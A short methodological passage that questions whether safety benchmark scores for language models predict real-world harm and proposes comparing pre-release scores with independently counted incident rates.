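A reply that breaks a developer's rules may harm nobody. The library assistant could reveal a loan to a patron who had already seen the book on her neighbour's table. It could also give a permitted answer that leads to serious harm, which the judge would not count. Williams and colleagues compare rates of flagged replies, and Yu and colleagues estimate how many people might receive a bad reply. Neither team relates a benchmark score to recorded harm, and Yu and colleagues note that benchmarks typically provide no direct way to do so. These studies therefore don't test the plausible claim that a model with a better score on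 a static harm dataset does less harm in use.

A researcher could test how well scores predict behaviour after release by comparing each model's pre-release scores with its number of confirmed incidents, collected by someone other than the developer. Incidents would need to be counted per million messages, because a popular model can have more of them even if it is safer. The comparison would also need to account for guard models and other safeguards that were not part of the original test. With 20 unrelated models, the correlation between scores and incident rates would need to be about 0.44 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance.
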